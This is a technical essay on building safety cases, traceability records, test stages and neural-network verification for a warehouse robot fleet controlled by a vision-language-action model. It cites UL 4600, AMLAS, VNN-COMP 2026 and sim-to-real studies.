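UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, is a standard for judging safety cases for autonomous vehicles. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists topics a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the validation of functions based on machine learning. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which sets out the scope of the third edition, includes infrastructure and support services in the assessment when they affect safety. It also describes the standard's lists of points to consider as incomplete, with design teams expected to add their own.

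For the fleet, these lists would be a useful check for missing topics, such as maintenance or the wireless network. UL 4600 would also require more precise evidence about perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft put to a vote required at least two error rates, one for missing real objects and one for detecting objects that aren't there. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between missing a person, which may cause an injury, and a false detection, which causes a needless stop.

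UL 4600 leaves important decisions to the company. Koopman and Widen observe that whoever writes the safety case has latitude to decide what "safe" means. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a member of the voting committee, an independent assessor must check the case but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable.

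AMLAS, a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. Engineers return to an earlier stage when, for example, the model misses a requirement in testing.

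The method's main contribution here is to translate a safety requirement into something engineers can measure in a model. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues turn this into limits on the boxes that the model draws around people in an image. Each box may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits the person. They also require separate evidence that the model is robust, for example that it detects people correctly in all expected lighting and in any pose.

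AMLAS also requires training data to be relevant to the place of use, complete enough to cover its conditions, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. As one example of relevance, Imrie and colleagues say that engineers should collect data with the same camera model that the deployed system uses. If the fleet had had such a requirement, the technician's choice of camera for robot 41 would have visibly breached it.

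Turning hazards into checkable requirements takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for a learned pedestrian-detection component in an emergency braking system. It combines AMLAS with the ISO 21448 process, and AMLAS alone requires 34 pieces of documented evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, especially models that sort inputs into categories. A separate person detector for the fleet would fit AMLAS well, because engineers can compare its output with a correct label. The vision-language-action model fits less well, because it produces movements, and many different movements may be safe in the same situation.

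Imrie and colleagues face a similar problem in extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning. They recommend judging sequences of actions, because it is hard to define safety for a single action in a single state. For the fleet, engineers could check whether the arm stayed still the whole time someone was within reach. But if the company bought a model whose developer won't disclose its training data, good results in these tests would not fill that gap in the AMLAS evidence.

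AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct. If the company has overlooked the worker on the pallet, it could complete all six stages for the wrong requirement.

### Can a safety case mislead its own authors?

A team that has to argue that its robot is safe may look mainly for evidence that supports the argument. Leveson is among the best-known critics of safety cases for this confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean specifically an argument for why a system is safe. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae says one of her concerns is that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't show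 the same bias on a large scale.

The usual example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

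Readers draw different lessons from the review. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* treats it as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by encouraging paperwork at the expense of real safety. But Haddon-Cave, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, writes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He is criticizing how people did the work more than the method. This does not answer Leveson's concern, because the team's belief that the aircraft was safe may be why they did the work badly.

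*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that safety case authors search for doubts about their own argument, which it calls defeaters, and record them with the answers as an essential part of the case. It also describes a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false.

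In the fleet's safety case, a video of a robot failing to detect the worker on a pallet would rebut the claim that the sensors detect people early enough. Finding that everyone in the staged approaches stood on the floor would undercut the claim, because those tests would not show whether the robot can detect someone on a pallet.

The company could respond by fitting a second scanner at waist height and repeating the tests. It could also narrow the operating conditions by keeping people off pallets in aisles that robots use, though it would then need a way to enforce the rule. Or it could record the danger as a remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) limits that last option, because it holds that a safety case has failed to establish its main claim if its authors can neither eliminate nor mitigate a significant doubt.

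The search for doubts can be biased too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search may depend on the reviewers' expertise and become superficial. A team that already thinks its robot is safe can easily list many doubts it knows how to answer. It would probably find better ones by asking warehouse staff how they actually reach a loose label, or by paying an outside engineer to write the case that the robot is unsafe.

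Nobody has good evidence on how much these methods reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, even though they work at York, where some of the method was developed. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, because their effects are so hard to measure.

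## Keeping a record of what each robot is running and why

The fleet's safety case assumes that every robot has the same cameras as the tested robots, and that no later update has increased the braking delay. The company needs its traceability record to check such assumptions for a particular robot on a particular day. The record consists of items, such as a dataset or a test result, and links between them that an engineer can follow in either direction.

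### Items and links

Companies usually develop a vision-language-action model by starting with a base model that another developer has trained on broad data, then fine-tuning it, or training it further, on their own tasks. Fine-tuning produces new weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. The record has to cover the model's training history as well as the robot's parts and the building it works in.

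| Item | Example from the fleet | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm hits a worker reaching across a pallet | The requirements that control it |
| Requirement | The arm stays still while anyone is within reach | The tests that check it |
| Dataset version | Version 9, with 60,000 images | The batches of images in it and the people who labelled them |
| Base model | The supplier's release 3 | Its training data, if the supplier discloses them |
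| Fine-tuned weights | Weights 14 | The base model, dataset version and training code |
| Simulator version | Version 6.1, set for dry concrete | The test results it produced |
| Test result | 2,000 staged approaches without a failure | The requirement, the weights and the test robot's parts |
| Approval | The safety manager's signature of 12 May | The test results and the combination of versions it covers |
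| Robot | Serial number 37 | Its parts and everything installed on it |
| Sensor calibration | The body camera's measured position and angle | The camera and the robot |
| Site map | Map 31 | The robots that use it |
| Limits | 1.2 metres a second and 10 kg | The requirements behind them and the robots that use them |

Each link to a robot in the record needs a start date and an end date. If a technician overwrites "weights 13" with "weights 14", nobody can find out from the record what the robot was running before the change.

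*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a working system for the training part of this chain. It links each rollout, a recorded attempt at a task, to the review that accepted or rejected it, and then to the frozen dataset, the resulting weights, the evaluation and the decision to release. Across 500 rollouts, the links and reviews added 68 KiB per rollout to a raw recording of 72.6 MiB. This is an increase of only 0.09%, so storage is not a good reason to go without such a record. The developers used three types of robot on manipulation tasks and have not tested the system on a distributed fleet.

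### From the approved version to the installed one

A file name is weak evidence of what a robot is running, because anyone can give a different file the same name. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the entire contents of a file, is much better evidence. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whatever the size of the file. Changing a single model weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

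The company can use hashes to connect its approval with each robot:

1. After the tests, a program computes a hash for each file the test robots used, including the weights, control software, site map and limits.
2. The program puts these hashes in a manifest, a list that also states which robots and parts the approval covers.
3. The safety manager signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the manager can use.
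4. At startup, each robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them.
5. The robot computes hashes of its own files and compares them with the manifest. If any differ, it stays parked and reports which ones.

Calibration needs a different check because every robot has its own calibration file. The manifest can give a permitted range, such as a camera angle within half a degree of the design, and the record keeps the hash of each robot's file.

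Hashes only cover files, so they don't change when a brake wears or a camera gets knocked. An intruder who controls a robot's software may also be able to make it report the approved hashes while it runs something else. Makers can reduce this risk by putting the check in hardware that the software can't alter. If someone steals the private key, every signature made with it after the theft is suspect.

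The same technique can also be used during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a tool called AIBoMGen that produces a signed record as training runs. The record includes hashes and details of the datasets and the software environment, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

### Choosing a format

The simplest format is a requirements matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and columns for its hazards, tests and results. Untested requirements are easy to spot because their result cells are blank. But a basic matrix does not record versions or individual robots. If weights 12 passed a test, that test may still be ticked after the company has installed weights 14.

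A provenance graph is better for history. The basic types in W3C PROV, a web standard from 2013, are entities, activities and agents. Weights 14 would be an entity, the training run that generated them an activity, and the engineer responsible an agent. The standard doesn't define "hazard", "calibration" or "approval", so each company has to write its own definitions, which may differ from another company's. PROV also describes things that have already happened, so a test nobody has run doesn't show up as a gap.

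A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and licences. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have both added fields for AI models and datasets. These formats are a good way to receive information from a supplier because programs can read them and they can include hashes. But they mostly describe a product as released, so a bill of materials for weights 14 does not include robot 37's camera angle, the map it used on 9 June, or the hazard that led to a particular test.

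Some developers also publish a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, training and limits. Ando points out in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that model cards don't cover the robot's body, how it is integrated with the building or how it recovers from faults.

The fleet probably needs all of these except the model card, which is optional if the bill of materials is good. The matrix can show missing tests, the graph can connect items over time, and the bill of materials can list what each release contains. They must use the same identifiers, and hashes are convenient for files.

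### What the record should establish about data

A link from weights 14 to dataset version 9 is of little use if nobody knows what version 9 contains. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for AI in safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles, so a warehouse company can use it only by analogy. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine dataset safety properties taken from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

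Accuracy and correctness concern errors in the data, such as a label on the wrong object. Integrity means that nobody has altered or corrupted the data, which a hash can check. Data are representative if they resemble the conditions of use, and temporality concerns whether they are still current. Traceability means that an engineer can find out where an image came from and what people have done to it since. Verifiability means that someone can check whether the dataset meets its requirements.

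Abbaspour and colleagues explain completeness and independence with examples. A dataset for a car that will drive at night is incomplete if it has no night-time images. A dataset is also incomplete if it has only a few images of obstacles close to the car. Training and test data are not independent if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both. The model is then tested partly on images almost identical to those it learned from, so its score is too high.

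Traceability helps with several of the other properties. If every image is stored with its robot number and time, a program can search for neighbouring frames that were divided between the training and test sets. It could also flag test images from an aisle that appears in the training data. Overlap between aisles matters less if the fleet works in those same aisles, but the test score would then be poor evidence of performance in a second warehouse.

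### Software identification in vehicles

Vehicle regulators have a narrower system for matching software with approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers vehicle software updates, uses an identifier called the RXSWIN for the software that matters for approval under another regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number. In UL's example, the identifier for steering software would start with RX79 and end with the manufacturer's number for a specific version.

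Several of these rules would suit the fleet. The UN definition of a software update includes a change to configuration parameters, so a new speed limit counts even if the code stays the same. The UNECE rules require manufacturers to have a process that uniquely identifies every software version and the relevant hardware, along with data such as hashes for detecting changes. For vehicles with an RXSWIN, manufacturers must also be able to verify that the installed software versions match it. If a vehicle does not hold its RXSWIN, its software versions must be readable through a standard port. The approval authority or its testing body must keep the formal approval documents available for at least ten years after production of a vehicle type ends, and the manufacturer must do the same for any additional material it made available for inspection.

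An RXSWIN is an index to approved software and does not record the reasons behind it. An inspector who reads one from a car can use it to look up the steering software, but would need other records to find out which images trained a model or which hazard a test addressed.

### Which robots learned from a bad batch?

Suppose the fleet's model learns to mark hands in each image as well as to choose movements. A reviewer discovers that a new labelling contractor labelled gloved hands as packaging in batch 207. To find out which weights and robots this affects, the company uses a program that follows the links forward from that batch.

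Dataset versions 9 and 10 contain the batch. The company trained weights 14 on version 9 and weights 15 on version 10, but never released weights 15. It made weights 16 by training weights 14 further on version 11, which doesn't contain the batch. A search for weights trained directly on the bad images would miss weights 16, even though they may have inherited the error from weights 14. Part of the batch also went into the test images that engineers used to approve weights 13.

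| Weights in use | Connection with batch 207 | Robots | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 15 | Keep them working |
| 13 | Wrong labels in the test images only | 20 | Correct the labels and score the test again |
| 14 | Trained on the batch | 40 | Keep them away from people and test them with gloved hands |
| 16 | Trained further from weights 14 | 25 | Keep them away from people and test them with gloved hands |

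The search finds 65 robots whose weights may have been affected by the error, and 20 more whose test result is unreliable. It does not show that any robot ignores gloved hands, because a few hundred wrong labels among 60,000 images may have had no effect. But it lets the company decide within minutes which robots to restrict. Without the links, the company would have to restrict all 100 or guess.

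### What was robot 37 running?

On 9 June at 14:12, robot 37 strikes a shelf. Nobody is hurt, but the company wants to know which approval and tests covered the robot's exact configuration. An engineer looks up that configuration by serial number and time of collision, since the robot may have been updated afterwards. The dated links show weights 14, map 31, the current limits and a camera calibration from 2 June.

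Approval 22 covers weights 14 with map 30. Approval 24 covers weights 13 with map 31, which the company drew after workers moved some shelves. The company had approved the robot's weights and its map, but never the two together. The robot started anyway because the startup check compared each file separately with a list of approved hashes. If the check had compared the whole set with a single manifest, the robot would not have started.

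The tests for approval 22 used the old shelf positions, and the tests for approval 24 used different weights, which may move the arm differently. Neither set shows whether weights 14 leave enough room in the new layout. This untested combination is a good lead, but a slipping wheel could also have caused the collision, and the engineers need the robot's operating data from those seconds to tell. In the meantime, they search for the same combination and find eight other robots to take out of service.

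### How records break

Both searches worked because every link existed and was correct. In practice, the first gap may be at the base model. If the supplier does not disclose its training data, a backward search ends at the supplier's name, and the company can't find out whether the base model was also trained on mislabelled hands. The company can still record a hash of the weights it received, test the model and ask for a contract that requires the supplier to report data errors. A model that runs on the supplier's cloud servers is harder to trace because the company never receives the weights, so it can't hash them.

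Staff may also change site settings by hand. During a busy week, a supervisor might raise the top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 metres a second. With the delay and braking from the earlier calculation, the stopping distance rises from 0.75 to 1.08 metres. The hash of the changed limits file will match no approval. If nobody hashes the settings, the first sign may be a measured speed above the approved limit. Maps and settings can affect safety, though companies can easily treat them as office data. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, gives the layout of railway signals as an example of data on which people's safety depends.

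Learning in the field creates a different problem because the weights keep changing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots whose shared experience improves a vision-language-action model during deployment, with operators marking the outcomes. Different versions of the model may have generated that experience, so the record has to show which version produced each attempt. If each of the 100 warehouse robots learned separately and updated itself after every shift, the fleet would create 25,000 sets of weights a year. A growing number of hashes that match no approval would be a sign of this. The company could instead collect experience from all the robots, train one new version centrally and freeze it for testing before any robot uses it.

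Missing calibration data can be harder to notice. Two robots may have identical records yet behave differently because one has a camera turned by two degrees, which misplaces an object 2 metres away by about 7 centimetres. An automatic check can help by flagging any robot whose camera was fitted after its latest calibration. This check would have flagged robot 41 on the day of its repair if the technician had recorded the new camera but skipped the calibration.

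Finally, people may fill in links afterwards to satisfy an audit. Signs of this include hundreds of links created in the same week, approvals entered months after the robots started work, and a test dated before the weights it supposedly tested. Ando recommends basing evidence on time-stamped data from the robot and its software wherever possible, rather than on labels that people add later. For the fleet, the training program should record the link to its dataset as it runs, and the robot should report each installation itself.

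A tamper-evident log helps protect those entries. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. *Traceable World State* (2026) includes a log of this general kind for a robot's changing picture of its surroundings, and its prototype detected the log faults in its developers' tests. Such a log can reveal a later alteration, but not an entry that was false from the start. The company should also allow corrections, as long as each one is dated and leaves the old entry in place.

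### How complete are real records?

The best recent figures cover public models, not robot fleets. Erfan and colleagues studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used an open-source tool to generate an AI bill of materials from each model's public information, then scored each bill on how many of the expected fields were filled. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

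Every model had a name and version number, but only 39.35% listed a dataset, 16.74% described technical limitations and 9.76% included a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were meaningful. A company that judges its record by counting filled fields could therefore greatly overestimate the record's quality.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because that is a standard part of a model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Also, about 84% of the models were text generators. The results are most relevant to the fleet if its base model comes from a public site, because that model's developers may never have recorded the information that a forward or backward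 search needs.

No comparable count seems to exist for robots at work, although Ando includes the completeness of traceability in the evidence that a robot is ready for deployment. The company can measure how complete its own records are. A program can check all 100 robots' records for missing links, but someone has to open a robot to see whether its camera is the one on record. If an engineer inspects 20 robots chosen at random and finds no mistakes, up to 12 of the other 80 robots could still have wrong records, at the usual 95% confidence level.

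### A complete record of an unsafe robot

A complete and accurate record does not show that a version is safe, because it can contain a poor decision along with all the evidence for it. In the *RoboLineage* tests, experts had rejected 194 of the 500 rollouts, but the automated review accepted about four of those 194 (2.1%) for training. Each would have entered the dataset with its review and hash correctly recorded. The links would help an engineer find these rollouts later, but only after someone had a reason to doubt them.

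An approval has the same weakness, because a signature proves who approved a set of files but not that the tests were good. All 100 robots could have the approved weights, the right cameras, a current map and a valid signature, and still fail to detect the worker kneeling on a pallet. To discover that failure, someone has to stage the scene and check whether the robot stops.

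## Verifying the system before release

Engineers begin with tests in which a failure can't hurt anyone, then introduce real computers, real motion and real people step by step. If they began by asking someone to kneel on a pallet to see whether a robot stops, the person could be injured if the brakes responded late.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out | Condition for moving on |
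|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Whether the model, scanner and brakes each meet their own requirements | How they affect one another | Each component passes, with its version on record |
| Simulation | How the software behaves over thousands of scenes when each movement changes what the cameras see next | Real grip, real delays and anything missing from the simulator | No unexplained violation in the required scenes, and a simulator that agrees with real measurements |
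| Hardware in the loop | Whether the robot's real computers and network respond in time while a simulator supplies the sensor data | Real contact and braking | The brake command arrives in time in every run, including runs with deliberate faults |
| Closed-site trials | Real stops and grips, and contact with dummies | Busy, distracted people and rare events | The robot passes the staged scenes, and the results match the simulation |
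| Supervised operation | Behaviour in the actual warehouse, with its dust, shift changes and habits | Failures too rare to appear in the trial period | Near misses and human corrections stay below agreed limits for an agreed number of hours |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safeguards and evidence for robots, describes a similar sequence. In that sequence, advancing generally requires evidence that a safety claim still holds as the tests become more realistic and exposure increases.

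Simulation can reveal model errors that component tests miss. In a test on recorded images, the model receives the next recorded image whatever movement it chose. If it steers the gripper 1 centimetre too far left each time, it passes because every movement is nearly right. In simulation, each movement starts where the last one ended, so the errors can add up, and after 20 movements the gripper may be 20 centimetres off.

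Hardware-in-the-loop tests are well suited to creating faults on purpose. Engineers can delay a message by 200 milliseconds, drop images or give a sensor reading the wrong time stamp. The survey recommends checking whether the system detects the fault, contains it and then falls back to a suitable safer state.

When a system fails at a late stage, engineers should return to an earlier one. If a robot clips a shelf on the closed site, they add that scene to the simulator and run it again. If the simulated robot doesn't hit the shelf, they have found a fault in the simulator as well as in the robot.

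During supervised operation, the company might run five robots at reduced speed with a trained person watching each one. That person can notice odd behaviour, but reacts too slowly to replace the safety controller.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a pass. The survey's main measure is the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose a robot delivers its carton in 48 of 50 trials but swings its arm over someone in three of those 48. Its task success rate is 96%, but its safe-success rate is 90%. Robot 41's near miss would be an unsafe success, but a test that recorded only deliveries would count it as a pass.

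### Choosing the scenes

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a scene and how it unfolds, then check the robot's behaviour against its requirements. They also need to measure coverage, which is how much of the range of possible scenes they have tested.

Some researchers have measured neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's computing units, or neurons, that respond strongly in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't reveal a fault in a line of code that it never runs. But a neuron doesn't have a fixed function as a line of code does. The same neurons may respond to a standing worker and to one kneeling on a pallet, so a test set could activate nearly all the network's neurons without including the kneeling worker.

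*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda based on discussions at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Citing a 2023 study of tests for autonomous vehicles, they write that neuron coverage is often hard to interpret and correlates only weakly with finding defects. They prefer to define coverage over objects, spatial relations, interactions, trajectories and environmental conditions.

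For the fleet, engineers might choose six postures for a person, five positions relative to the pallet, four ways of moving, three light levels, four loads and three robot speeds. That makes 4,320 combinations. Staging each one for five minutes would take 360 hours, so the company would probably run them all in simulation and stage only some of them.

One way to select scenes is to include every pair of values at least once, which takes only a few dozen scenes. The selection would include a worker on a pallet in dim light and a worker leaning out from a pallet. It might not include a worker leaning out from a pallet in dim light, because that combines three values. Engineers therefore need to add the combinations that worried them during hazard analysis and those in which the simulated robot only just stopped in time.

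Language models can write scenarios quickly, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they may produce impossible ones, such as objects in unrealistic positions. They suggest checking each scenario against explicit rules about physics and the site. Such rules could reject a scenario in which a worker stands inside a shelf, for example, but couldn't supply one that neither the language model nor the engineers had thought of.

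*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated test cases by the cause of the danger, so that engineers don't mistake many variants of one problem for broad coverage. For example, five hundred scenes in which a pallet hides a worker may differ in lighting and clothing but still test mainly one weakness.

### How far to trust a simulator

Most of the 4,320 results will come from a simulator, so the company has to know how well the simulator predicts real behaviour. The most direct check is to run the same scenes in simulation and in reality. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a practical way to match the starting positions. The researchers overlaid the simulated starting position on the live camera picture, and a person moved the real objects until they lined up. The researchers then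 ran each policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) from the same start in both settings.

In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired simulated and real runs had the same outcome in 56% to 91% of cases. In the pairs that differed, the policy succeeded only in simulation 57 times and only in reality 10 times.

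The GR00T N1.7 policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The developers attribute the low real success rates on bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin being much lighter than the simulated one, and so easier to push away. A wrong weight in a simulation is hard to spot because it isn't visible in the simulated images.

The developers advise treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real performance, which is sensible for their simulator but not as a general rule. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy called π0 stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. Real and simulated success on that task still had a correlation of 0.883, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That correlation was based on just three policies, and it measures whether the scores rise and fall together, not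 whether they are equal.

Some newer evaluations replace the physics simulator with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the cameras would see after each movement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success for six policies on the same 90 sessions and found a correlation of 0.983. With only six policies, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.85 to 0.998. The world model also received each policy's sequence of movements in advance, so the policies did not have to react to its predicted images.

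*RoboWorld* (2026) is a harder test in this respect because its policies respond to the generated images. Across eight policies, its correlation with a real-world leaderboard was 0.989. These results are impressive for choosing between policies. But a release decision depends on the failure rate itself, and if all eight policies were unsafe, a perfect ranking would only identify the least unsafe one.

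Both evaluations also relied on an AI model to judge success from the generated video. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the best of 13 AI judges on one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If a judge were right 77% of the time on each, it would give a score of about 75% to a robot with a true success rate of 96%. It might still rank robots correctly, which helps explain how estimated success rates can correlate well with true rates and still be inaccurate.

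Paired trials are often scarce. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated ranking against reality on only one task with three policies, because its scenes are very hard to recreate accurately in the real world. A company that buys a simulator should ask how many paired trials support it and whether they involved robots and tasks similar to its own.

For safety, the company should compare the fleet's simulated and real results on measures such as stopping distance, delay, contact force and the smallest gap between the arm and a person, as well as task success. Suppose engineers compare 60 real stops with simulated ones and find that the real robot sometimes travels 8 centimetres further. They should fail any simulated run that ends with less than 8 centimetres to spare. If all 60 stops were on dry concrete, they have no basis for trusting the simulator on a wet floor.

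### Proving a property of a neural network

Even a perfect simulator tests only the scenes that engineers run. Formal verification instead aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem for a neural network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S. The verifier must show that Φ(x) is outside S for every x in X.

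For example, suppose a tiny network takes the clear distance ahead, x, which is between 0 and 2 metres, and outputs a speed of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) metres a second, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The speed rises with the distance until it reaches 1 metre a second and then stays there. Suppose engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 metres a second.

The simplest method computes a range for each part separately. The first part is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the speed is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method combines the highest value of the first part with the lowest value of the second, and no single distance produces both.

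The verifier can tighten the bound by dividing the input range, a method called branch and bound. For distances up to 1 metre, the first part is at most 1 and the second is 0, so the speed is at most 1. The verifier then cuts the remaining range into five pieces of 0.2 metres. Between 1.4 and 1.6 metres, for example, the first part is at most 1.6 and the second is at least 0.4, so the speed is at most 1.2. The other four pieces give the same bound, which completes the proof.

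Better tools track how the parts relate. Above 1 metre, the two parts are x and x − 1, so their difference is always 1 and no further cutting is necessary. Some tools track these relationships with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several directions. Because several outputs can share a direction, the zonotope preserves some of the connections between them.

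In larger networks, the number of pieces can become enormous. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks therefore often use sound but incomplete methods, which should never certify a false property but may fail to certify a true one.

### What the latest competition could prove

The best public comparison of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 results. A tool could settle a case by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with bounds that preserve such relationships.

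| Network | Parameters | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets stated rules over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| MetaRoom, which recognises indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays correct when the camera moves slightly | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays correct when pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
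| Small vision transformers, which classify tiny images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The winner proved every property set for the largest network, which has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. Transformers contain more complicated operations than the ReLU in the tiny network, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases that a basic method could easily prove. The difficulty of verifying transformers matters for robots because most vision-language-action models use them.

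Another tool, ACT, reported that it had verified all 200 transformer cases. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known violations, so a tool that certifies false properties may go undetected. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. Verification tools can have bugs, and the organisers eventually want to require proofs along with the tools' answers.

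The properties are also narrow. MetaRoom is the most relevant to the fleet because it concerns indoor camera movement, but its example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. The fleet's signed manifest allows the camera angle to vary by half a degree, 2,000 times as much. Proofs about small changes to a known image don't show that a network will recognise a worker in a new one.

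### Why a proof for the whole robot is out of reach

Vision-language-action models commonly have billions of parameters. The newest verification work on large transformers covers only parts of each model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but not on the model's final output. Attention determines how much each part of the input affects the others.

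Written instructions are also hard to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input in the worst case. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-piece instructions. The fleet can avoid this problem because warehouse software writes its instructions. If the software uses only 200 fixed sentences, engineers can check each one.

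They can't do the same with images. To prove that the robot stops for every kneeling worker, they would first have to define the set of all images that contain one, and nobody knows how to write that definition in terms of pixels. Zheng and colleagues similarly observe that individual pixels carry too little meaning.

The proof would also have to cover a sequence of movements. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that existing tools can follow a set of possible states step by step when the controller receives a few numbers, such as position and speed. A controller that receives images also needs a model of the camera, so the researchers use a learned model that turns each state into a single image.

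VNN-COMP includes a similar problem, in which a network that generates pictures stands in for the camera of a taxiing aircraft. Only four numbers vary: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. A proof of this kind covers only the pictures that the network standing in for the camera can generate, which may not show the effects of a dusty lens or a worker in an unusual position.

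Nobody can yet prove that a whole vision-language-action model will control a robot safely in an open warehouse. Zheng and colleagues call end-to-end verification of such systems computationally intractable.

### Dividing the proof

Zheng and colleagues instead recommend assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write a guarantee for each component and list the assumptions that guarantee depends on. They then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from the declared operating conditions.

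| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | People have their feet on the floor | It reports a person at 2.45 m or more |
| Speed limiter | The reported clear distance is correct and current | The commanded speed never exceeds the safe speed |
| Safety controller | Its computer and network work within tested limits | The brakes engage within 0.25 s of a reading that calls for a stop |
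| Brakes | The floor is dry and the carton weighs 10 kg or less | The robot slows at 1.6 m/s² or more |

The vision-language-action model doesn't appear in the table. The speed limiter's guarantee has to hold whatever speed the model requests, so engineers can prove it without analysing the model. The limiter is a short piece of ordinary code that works with a few numbers, which makes a formal proof realistic.

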